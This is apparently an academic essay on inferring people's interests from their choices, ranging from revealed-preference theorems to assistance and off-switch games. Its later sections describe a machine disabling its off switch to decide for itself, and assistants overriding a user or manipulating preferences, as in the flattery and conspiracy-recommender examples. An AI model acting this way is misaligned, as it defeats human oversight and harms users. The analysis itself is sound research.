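The basic result in economics is a representation theorem. Suppose someone can compare any two options on a finite list, and that whenever she ranks *a* at least as high as *b* and *b* at least as high as *c*, she also ranks *a* at least as high as *c*. Then every option can have a number *u* such that

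$$u(a) \ge u(b) \iff a \succsim b$$

The proof scores each option by counting the options, itself included, that she ranks no higher than it. If she ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, then by the consistency condition everything that counts towards *b*'s score also counts towards *a*'s, so *a*'s score is at least as large. If she strictly prefers *a* to *b*, *a*'s score is larger, because *a* counts towards its own score but not *b*'s.

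Similar theorems cover messier data. Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which a finite record of purchases at various prices could have come from someone maximising a utility function. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends it to choices between lotteries and choices about when to consume.

Benefit does not appear in any of these theorems, so even someone who consistently chose what was worst for him would have a valid utility function. Suppose that Darwall's depressed person ranks an evening in bed above a film, and the film above seeing friends, so that the three options score 3, 2 and 1. Someone who needs rest after an operation may have the same ranking, and she would then get the same scores, because the ranking is the theorem's only input. The scores cannot reflect the fact that staying in bed is good for her and bad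 for him.

### Preferences as evidence of well-being

One response keeps preferences as the standard but counts only some of them. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from his true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the person's informed preferences when he is in a fit state to choose. Lonnie's manifest preference is for milk, but his true preference is for clear fluids. Harsanyi thinks morality should serve true preferences, but he concedes that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences "and, even more so, about their true preferences".

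The economist James Mirrlees, whose essay follows Harsanyi's in the same volume, ran into this problem while working on taxation. To find the best way of redistributing income, he needed to know how much each person gains from income and loses by working. The hours people choose to work give some information, but he pointed out that many different utility functions predict the same hours. He also thought that a person's own view of his well-being might need correcting for errors of foresight or memory, since people may give too little weight to their future experiences. He suggested judging what is best for people by what they would do if they managed to behave like the rational agent of textbooks.

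Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because people sometimes choose for the sake of others and sometimes, out of ignorance, prefer what is worse for them. But they hold that preferences can still be evidence of welfare. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, calls this the best reason for governments to respond to preferences, and sees little reason to satisfy them when they are poor evidence of welfare.

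According to Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hausman's account treats a choice as good evidence when the chooser

- has true beliefs about the available options,
- is a competent judge of what is good for her, and
- is aiming at her own well-being.

Several people from the previous sections fail one of these conditions. Lonnie misjudges what milk will do to him. Teresa, who gave up music to help the poor, is not aiming at her own well-being, and neither is the depressed man. Hersch adds the example of a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him and that he could quit, but smokes anyway out of weakness of will.

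To check the second condition, an economist must already know something about what is good for people. Hausman says platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch points out that policy-makers don't need to study choices when a platitude settles the matter. He therefore reads Hausman as arguing that if choices are reliable in cases where platitudes let us check them, they are probably reliable in similar cases where no platitude applies, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

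Hersch grants the extrapolation for the sake of argument but objects that it works equally well for other measures. Platitudes also support life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy figures, so when these disagree with people's choices about a policy, Hausman's account doesn't favour the choices. This seems right, though it doesn't affect Hausman's more modest claim that choices are evidence. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, challenges that claim, arguing that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable. A small calculation shows why the choices alone cannot establish this.

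### The smoker's two explanations

Suppose that a man who is offered a cigarette takes it nine times in ten. A logit model, a standard statistical model of choice, assumes that the odds of taking it depend on how far its utility exceeds that of refusing:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{take})}{P(\text{refuse})} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

So the cigarette has a choice utility 2.2 higher than refusing, in units set by how random his choices are. This gap is the sum of the benefit *b* that he gets from smoking and a bias *β*, which is whatever else pushes him towards the cigarette, such as craving or habit. We can infer only that *b* + *β* = 2.2 from his choices. A benefit of 2.2 with no bias fits perfectly, in which case smoking is good for him, but so does a benefit of −1 with a bias of 3.2, in which case it harms him. Watching him for another ten years would give a more accurate estimate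 of the sum but wouldn't help us divide it.

An experiment can give a figure for the benefit only if the experimenter assumes that there is some situation in which the man chooses without bias. Suppose that he takes a cigarette only half the time when the packet is out of sight, which brings the gap down to zero. If hiding the packet changes only the bias, the sight of it was responsible for 2.2 of the bias. But some bias may remain when the packet is hidden. If none does, the benefit is zero. If a bias of 1 remains, the benefit is −1, as in the second account.

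A related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes every reward function for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. There are far too many to identify one from the behaviour alone. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

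Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. One picks the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Another, explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, adds a penalty to favour rewards that are zero in all but a few situations. These rules produce a usable answer, but mathematical convenience does not make a reward more likely to be someone's real aim. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, offer a more principled solution for agents that randomise in a known way, as the logit smoker does. The frequencies of such an agent's choices give information about how much more it values one option than another.

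### When the chooser may be irrational

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which says what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all his biases. An observer who knows his behaviour π perfectly still has to find a pair for which

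$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. At least three absurd pairs of planner and reward function therefore explain everything the smoker does. He may want nothing and act mechanically. He may be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do exactly what he does. Or he may be perfectly perverse, always choosing the action he hates most.

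Without further assumptions, nothing that someone does to help the agent can keep the loss below half of the worst possible loss for every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, makes matters worse. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, since a program only has to specify the behaviour and add a line or two. A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full account would have to include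 the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that sensible accounts are longer rests on informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Their result about reversed rewards is firmer, though it assumes a reasonable programming language. If both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair are negated, the two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to think that the smoker likes cigarettes rather than loathes them.

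Neither more data nor simplicity breaks the tie, so choosing an explanation requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational or what a person is likely to value. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make only random mistakes. For the smoker, this gives a benefit of 2.2. The assumption gives the wrong answer whenever someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate it along with the preferences. Using the smoker's statement that he wishes he could stop requires assuming that he means what he says. Talking is behaviour too, and a perverse planner could also explain it. Assistance games, in which a machine serves a person whose reward function it does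 not know, also need a normative assumption.

People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and one in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The theorem is not a reason to give up on learning what is good for people, but it does mean that anyone who infers a benefit from behaviour relies on an assumption and should be able to state it.

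### Engagement and benefit on an online platform

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that sincerely wants to make its users better off but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, and they explicitly assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

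The user sees a stream of posts or videos. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. While system 2 wants more, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

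A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. The chance of stopping after each item is 1 − *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase the user gets nothing from the content but stays as long as system 1 keeps biting. The chance of at least one extra item is *p*, of at least two *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected length of a visit *T* and its expected net benefit *S* are therefore

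$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v}{1-q} - W\,E[T]$$

The second formula rearranges the one in the paper. It holds as long as the result is not negative. If the result would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Written this way, the condition for engagement and benefit to part company is easy to see. Suppose that a change to the content makes visits longer by Δ*T* on average. The user is worse off if

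$$W\,\Delta T > \Delta\!\left(\frac{\bar v}{1-q}\right)$$

that is, if the extra time costs more than the extra value that system 2 gets. When visits get longer only because *p* has gone up, the right-hand side is zero and every additional item is a pure loss of *W*. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. With $\bar v$ = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

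| Content | *q* | *p* | Expected items per visit | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average visit length, but the user gets four times as much out of the content in the second row. A platform that measures only visit length cannot distinguish the two cases. If it keeps raising *p*, engagement climbs steadily until *p* reaches 0.8, and just beyond that the user quits altogether. This may be why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

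Moreish content can benefit the user. Suppose more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that $\bar v$ = 3 + *p*, with *q* still at 0.5. As *p* increases, the user's benefit rises to a peak of about 4.2 when *p* is about 0.29. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.85, where the user sees nearly eight items a visit and gains nothing.

Impulsiveness isn't necessary for the problem either. If *p* stays at zero, *q* rises to 0.75 and the value of each item halves to 1.5, the visit doubles from two items to four. The total value stays at 6, but the benefit drops from 4 to 2. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than other available content, it must either be more moreish or have a higher *q* and a lower value per item. They also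 prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

A platform needs information besides visit length to find out which situation it is in. It could ask people after each visit how worthwhile it was. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if *p* is larger than *q*, and eventually rises if *q* is larger. The platform could also count how many people come back. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so opening it is better evidence of benefit than staying on it. This assumes that system 2 accurately predicts how much time system 1 will waste. A user who underestimates this will keep opening an app that makes her worse off.

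### Choices that depend on the setting

Kleinberg and colleagues can say what the user really wants because they assume she has a system 2 with definite preferences. Behavioural welfare economists, who try to measure well-being from inconsistent choices, have argued about whether real people have such preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a well-known 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back, had a median valuation of $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference is hard to justify, but it is unclear whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

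Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose inferring what is better for a person only from choices that don't conflict with each other. Roughly, *x* is better than *y* for a person if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If one student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the mug would be better for her than $2, and $10 would be better than the mug, but the mug and $5 would be unranked. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, and no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

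Because the criterion never overrules a choice, it cannot rank smoking against abstaining for the man who takes nine cigarettes in ten. If he took all ten, it would rank smoking above abstaining, so it cannot detect a mistake that somebody makes every time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding choices made in "suspect" conditions that impair a person's attention or thinking. If the man had a craving on the nine occasions when he smoked and was clear-headed on the tenth, discarding the nine leaves only his choice to abstain, so abstaining ranks above smoking. This ranking depends on judging that a craving impairs thinking rather than simply making a cigarette more valuable to him.

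Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors, an approach Hausman calls preference purification. Sunstein and Thaler describe these error-free choices as the ones people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker worked out a numerical version for a doctor treating an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives extra weight to losses and misjudges probabilities, then sets the parameters for both distortions to the values that expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

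Infante and colleagues object that all this assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with clear preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. They imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information in the world. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasoning does not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he has no ranking of the two foods, though he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. Joe's choice may then depend on the display without being a mistake, and there is no hidden preference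 to recover. If we required a rational agent to rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

The statistician Leonard Savage once made two choices that together violated his own axioms. Given a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, he took the certain money. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, he chose the chance at the larger prize. He then imagined a hundred lottery tickets, saw that in each problem 89 of them paid the same whichever option he took, and changed his second answer. He thought he had corrected an error. But changing his first answer instead would also have satisfied the axioms, so they cannot show that he had held his final preference all along.

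Defenders of purification have replied. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent if rationality means having attitudes that fit together, rather than reasoning in a certain way. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but Joe's attitudes would fit together whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies the principles that conflict here, including consumer sovereignty, which says that a person's own choices determine what is good for him, and the principle that what is good for him does not depend on irrelevant features of the setting. Since Joe's choices do depend on such features, a theorist has to decide which principle to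 rely on.

The objection is strongest where a person has to weigh different kinds of goods. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, because those options can be ranked objectively by price. Kleinberg's user falls between these two cases, since she may have no exact figure for the value of a video but can be quite sure that the last two hours were not worth it.

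### Preferences that an AI system can change

The results so far assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while someone infers them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change those preferences. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat healthily. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

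In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can get a different score under each state's reward function, but the model has no rule for choosing which score to use.

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this −100 in his natural state and +100 once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up his ratings as he makes them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time implicitly use this objective.

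Using the person's initial ratings throughout has two faults, although it sounds safer. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever recovers. Second, the system can make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he rates every day at −10.

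Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each of the others also has a flaw. Using the person's final ratings leaves the system free to change her, because her earlier ratings don't count. Carroll and colleagues liken this to training chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers, which can reward flattery. A system that looks only one step ahead will not plan to persuade her over a long period, but it will still serve clickbait. Using the ratings the person would have had if the system had done nothing can still send Derek into poetry. Forbidding the system to change how her preferences develop often leaves it with nothing useful to do. Using the ratings from one privileged state works well if the designer picks the right state, but picking it was the original problem.

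Their own proposal allows influence only when every possible version of the person would accept it. A plan π must do at least as well as inaction according to every reward function:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

This rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with cognitive states in place of settings, and has a similar weakness. When the versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, inaction may be the only plan that passes. That result is sensible for conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a system offering piano lessons to a child who hates them now (−100) and will come to love them (+100). The rule still recommends doing nothing, though many parents would book the lessons.

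## Formal models of deciding when interests are unknown

Parents who book piano lessons for a reluctant child do not know whether she will ever love the piano. They are betting on what is good for her, and decision theory can score that bet like any other. Let *t* stand for what is good for a person, and treat it as an uncertain quantity, like tomorrow's weather. Each possible value of *t* has a probability *p(t)*, and *u(a, t)* is how much an act *a* would benefit the person if *t* were true. The expected benefit of the act is

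$$EB(a) = \sum_t p(t)\,u(a,t)$$

The calculation is the same as for the walker with the umbrella, but *u* must now measure benefit, so a choice utility is unsuitable.

The same quantities give the value of finding out. Someone who learns *t* before acting can pick the best act for each value of *t*, so the knowledge is worth

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\max_a u(a,t) \;-\; \max_a \sum_t p(t)\,u(a,t)$$

This is never negative, because a person who learns *t* can still do what she would have done anyway.

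### What it is worth to Aethelred to find out

Aethelred told his financial planner that he wanted to retire at 60. Suppose that his well-being depends mainly on one of two things, rest or a daily purpose, and that the probability of rest is 0.7. (Most people need some of both, but two clean cases keep the sums short.)

| | Rest matters (0.7) | Purpose matters (0.3) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
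| Retire | 10 | −6 | 5.2 |
| Work on | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Find out first, then choose | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |

If he has to decide today, he should retire. Perfect knowledge would raise his expected benefit from 5.2 to 8.2, so it is worth 3.0. The whole gain comes from the three cases in ten where he would otherwise retire by mistake.

Real inquiries are less reliable. Suppose that a few weeks of unpaid leave would give him the right answer 80% of the time. With probability 0.62 the answer is "rest", and he retires with an expected benefit of 8.45. With probability 0.38 the answer is "purpose", which raises the probability that purpose matters from 0.3 to 0.63. The expected benefit is then 3.26 for working on and −0.11 for retiring, so he works on. The average over both answers is 6.48, and the leave is worth 1.28. If the leave gave the right answer less than about 65% of the time, it would be worth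 nothing, because retiring would have the higher expected benefit even after an answer of "purpose".

An analyst who equates Aethelred's stated goal with his interest sets the probability of rest to 1. Retiring then scores 10, and the calculated value of asking him anything is zero because the analyst has already assumed the answer. The same assumption would give zero for any client. If the right probability is 0.7, the analyst has estimated the expected benefit of retiring at nearly twice its correct value and skipped a conversation that could have been worth up to 3.0.

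Decision analysts measure the value of information in different ways. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, it can mean the expected gain in money for someone neutral about risk, the increase in expected utility, or the most a person should pay for the information. The 3.0 is an increase in expected benefit, and it is the most benefit he should give up to find out, whether in fees or in tiring months at work.

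### Putting different interests on one scale

Averaging over possible interests requires the numbers in every column of the table to be on the same scale. Suppose someone doubles the figures for purpose, so that retiring yields −12 and working on yields 8. Retiring then scores 3.4 and working on 3.8, so the advice changes from retiring to working on. Yet doubling a utility function does not change the choices it predicts, so a man who needs purpose would act the same way under either set of figures. Boutilier (2003), who calls the averaged score "expected expected utility", points out that decisions based on it depend on exactly how one writes each utility function down.

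Boutilier's solution applies when the best and worst outcomes are the same under every possible utility function, so that they can always be assigned 1 and 0. Aethelred's two options fail this condition, since retiring is best in one column and worst in the other. He could add outcomes that he would rank best and worst in either case, such as a long healthy life on a full pension and an early death in poverty. But he may benefit less from the long life on a pension if he needs purpose than if he doesn't, in which case the 1s in the two columns would not represent equal benefits.

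Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, drops Boutilier's condition and asks the person to compare outcomes paired with tastes. Aethelred would be asked whether he would rather work on as someone who needs purpose, or take a gamble between retiring as someone who needs rest and retiring as someone who needs purpose. His answers would fix the scale. These questions are odd, and nobody could check the answers against behaviour, because nobody gets to choose which of his possible selves he is. Answering them requires a judgement about how much good something does, and theories of well-being differ on how to make it. A hedonist would compare the pleasure in the two lives, while Heathwood would compare how strongly each life appeals to the man living it.

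### Learning by trying

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced adaptive utility in the 1970s. Their decision maker is unsure of her own utility function. She estimates how much she will enjoy something, tries it, and revises her beliefs about her tastes if it turns out better or worse than she expected. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe early exploration as an investment in information.

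This makes no difference to a single decision, because the person uses her average utilities, but it matters when she will choose again. Houlding's running example is a woman buying fruit at lunch who knows apples well and has never eaten a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her. A banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.9, so for a single lunch she should buy the apple. Suppose instead that she will buy lunch three times, and that eating a banana gives her an impression of how much she likes bananas that is right 70% of the time. Three apples are worth 3.00. Starting with a banana, and buying another only if she liked the last one, has an expected value of 3.02. She gives up 0.1 at the first lunch and expects to gain about 0.12 over the next two.

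Uncertainty about one's interests can also be a reason to delay an irreversible choice. Houlding describes a woman whose machine is out of order half the time. Over three periods, a permanent replacement costs 1.5 if she buys it now, 1 in the second period and 0.5 in the third. She is not sure how much the breakdowns trouble her, but her best estimate is a loss of 0.51 per period. If she treats that estimate as final, she should replace the machine at once, because waiting a period would raise her expected loss to 1.51. But if she waits a period, then replaces the machine if the period was worse than she expected and keeps it if it was better, her expected loss falls to 1.42. Aethelred's decision to work on for five years before thinking again has the same structure, provided that he pays attention to how those years feel.

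A little evidence suggests that shoppers behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of liquid detergent purchases in about 3,000 American households over three years. A model in which people sometimes try an unfamiliar brand to learn about it fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which they always buy what seems best at the time. Trying a new detergent costs little, so the result may not hold for more expensive purchases.

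Uncertainty about one's interests also affects the value of learning ordinary facts. Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants, one serving fish and the other lamb, but does not know which is which. If she knows that she likes fish and not lamb, seeing the menus raises her chance of a good dinner from one half to certainty. If she thinks she is equally likely to like only fish or only lamb, the menus are worth nothing to her, because she does not know which dish to look for. Houlding works through this case and then shows that better self-knowledge does not always make such information more valuable. If the diner becomes more confident that she likes both dishes equally, the menus lose value.

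Houlding doubts some of Cyert and DeGroot's explanations. They thought that learning about one's tastes could account for choices like Savage's inconsistent pair of lotteries. Houlding objects that this would work only if being offered two lotteries taught a person something about what she liked. They also explained fads as people revising their beliefs about products, whereas Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves change. The possibility that tastes change limits the whole approach, because a trial can reveal a taste only if the taste already existed.

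### Keeping options open

A person who expects to learn more about what is good for her has a reason to avoid closing off options. The economist Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. In the ordinary theory, a menu is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it, so combining two menus can never produce something better than both. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better. He proved that someone with such preferences, who also never thinks a menu worse for having more on it, chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. With probabilities written in, the value of a menu *M* is

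$$V(M) = \sum_t p(t)\,\max_{a \in M} u(a,t)$$

For Aethelred, for example, committing to retire is worth 5.2 and committing to keep working is worth 2.6, but being free to decide later is worth 8.2 if he will know by then what he needs. The difference between 8.2 and 5.2 is again the value of perfect knowledge, because being able to decide later is valuable only if he will know more by then.

Kreps's theorem is another way of inferring a person's beliefs from her choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended it to a richer set of menus and showed that the set of future tastes she is allowing for is then essentially unique. Ahn and Sarver combined her choice of menu with her later choices from it, and could then also identify the probabilities she assigns to those tastes. An observer might therefore work out what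 Aethelred thinks he may want at 65 from the options he refuses to give up at 60.

Dekel and colleagues also let the person sometimes prefer a shorter menu. The man who takes nine cigarettes in ten may leave the packet at home because he expects to want one and doesn't trust that desire. Kreps's formula cannot describe him, because it assumes that whatever a person picks later is best for her by then. The models of flexibility treat later tastes as the standard. But Bob, for example, would use his freedom to go on believing conspiracy theories, so later tastes can be as bad a guide to a person's interests as earlier ones.

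### Machines that are unsure what a person wants

AI research uses the same mathematics under the name of assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a person and a robot act in turn and receive the same payoff, based on the person's objective. Only the person knows that objective at the start. Because the robot's only aim is to do well by her, it has a reason to learn what she wants.

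Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple assistance game to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has an action in mind whose benefit to the human is *U*. It can go ahead at once, do nothing for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. If π(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action of benefit *U*, the machine's gain from waiting is

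$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose that an AI assistant has drafted Aethelred's letter of resignation. Retiring is 8 units better for him than continuing to work if he needs rest, which has a probability of 0.7, and 10 units worse if he needs purpose. Sending the letter immediately has an expected benefit of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.6. If the assistant shows him the letter first, and he knows what he needs, he approves it only if he needs rest, so the expected benefit is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The gain from deferring is 3.0, which is again the value of perfect knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human never does worse than acting, and does strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.

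The gain from deferring depends on the machine being uncertain and on Aethelred's decision tracking what is good for him. If the machine is sure that he needs rest, it expects him to approve the letter, so showing it to him gains nothing. If he decides correctly 80% of the time, the gain drops to 1.28, the same as for the weeks of leave. Below 65%, the gain from deferring is negative, because the machine has handed over the decision and cannot overrule him. The value of asking never falls below zero, because a planner can ignore an unreliable answer. If Aethelred is right only 60% of the time, the gain from deferring is −0.44, so a machine that cared only about his expected benefit would send the letter without showing him.

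When the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can separate the two effects:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how steeply her approval rises with benefit, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the gain from having a person at the switch who responds to how good the action is. The second is the machine's expected loss if the switch went off at random. In their example of a case where the second term outweighs the first, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car can judge quite well what it should do and the toddler can't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

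A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the machine extremely unsure, but a machine that is too unsure is bad at picking what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine does the most good when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Excess uncertainty does more harm when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the switch is the only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

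Later work relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality, including a human who always picks the worse option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this is an odd picture of human error and instead models people as having limited rationality. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, and that one that does may still fail to learn what people prefer.

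*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that deferring to a perfectly rational human can be a mistake if each side knows something the other does not. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails on 2.0 without crashing the computer, for a payoff of −1, while code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, for a payoff of −5. If the assistant always asks, the user must decide without knowing which code it has, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for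 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

If the assistant could tell her what code it had, she could make every decision herself and the payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the final decision without lowering the payoff. Partial changes have less predictable effects, and giving the human more information or the assistant less sometimes makes an optimal assistant defer less often.

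An assistance game assumes that the human knows her own objective, but Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, does not know his. He would press the switch to stop a machine from handing him clear fluids, but would let it hand him the milk. A machine that modelled him as rational would conclude that the fluids were bad for him. One that accounted for his mistake would calculate a negative gain from deferring and have a reason to override him, just as the car overrides the toddler. So uncertainty about the objective protects a person's control over the machine only while the machine rates her judgement as more reliable than its own. If the designers want Lonnie to decide even when he is wrong, they need a reason other than his expected benefit, such as the value of running one's own life.

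Some models address part of this problem. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the machine is uncertain about both the person's tastes and how noisy her judgement is, so it may treat a strange request as a mistake. The machine must still separate wants from errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the assistant a second kind of evidence. After each round, the assistant sees the reward that it and the human both received, though it never sees her preference and cannot tell what a different response would have earned. If that reward measured real benefit, such as how Lonnie felt the next morning, an assistant might learn that the fluids worked even though he kept asking for milk. In practice, somebody has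 to choose the measure, and if a platform used the length of a visit, the assistant would again have only behaviour to learn from.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. If he was right, there may be no true utility function for the machine to estimate, and so none among the candidates to which it assigns probabilities. Aethelred's 5.2 would also lack a basis if rest and purpose both mattered to him and no fixed amount of one made up for losing the other. The objection does not apply to every decision. An inquiry might still find an option that is better on both counts, such as a shorter working week, and recommending it would not require a common scale.

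### Interests missing from the model

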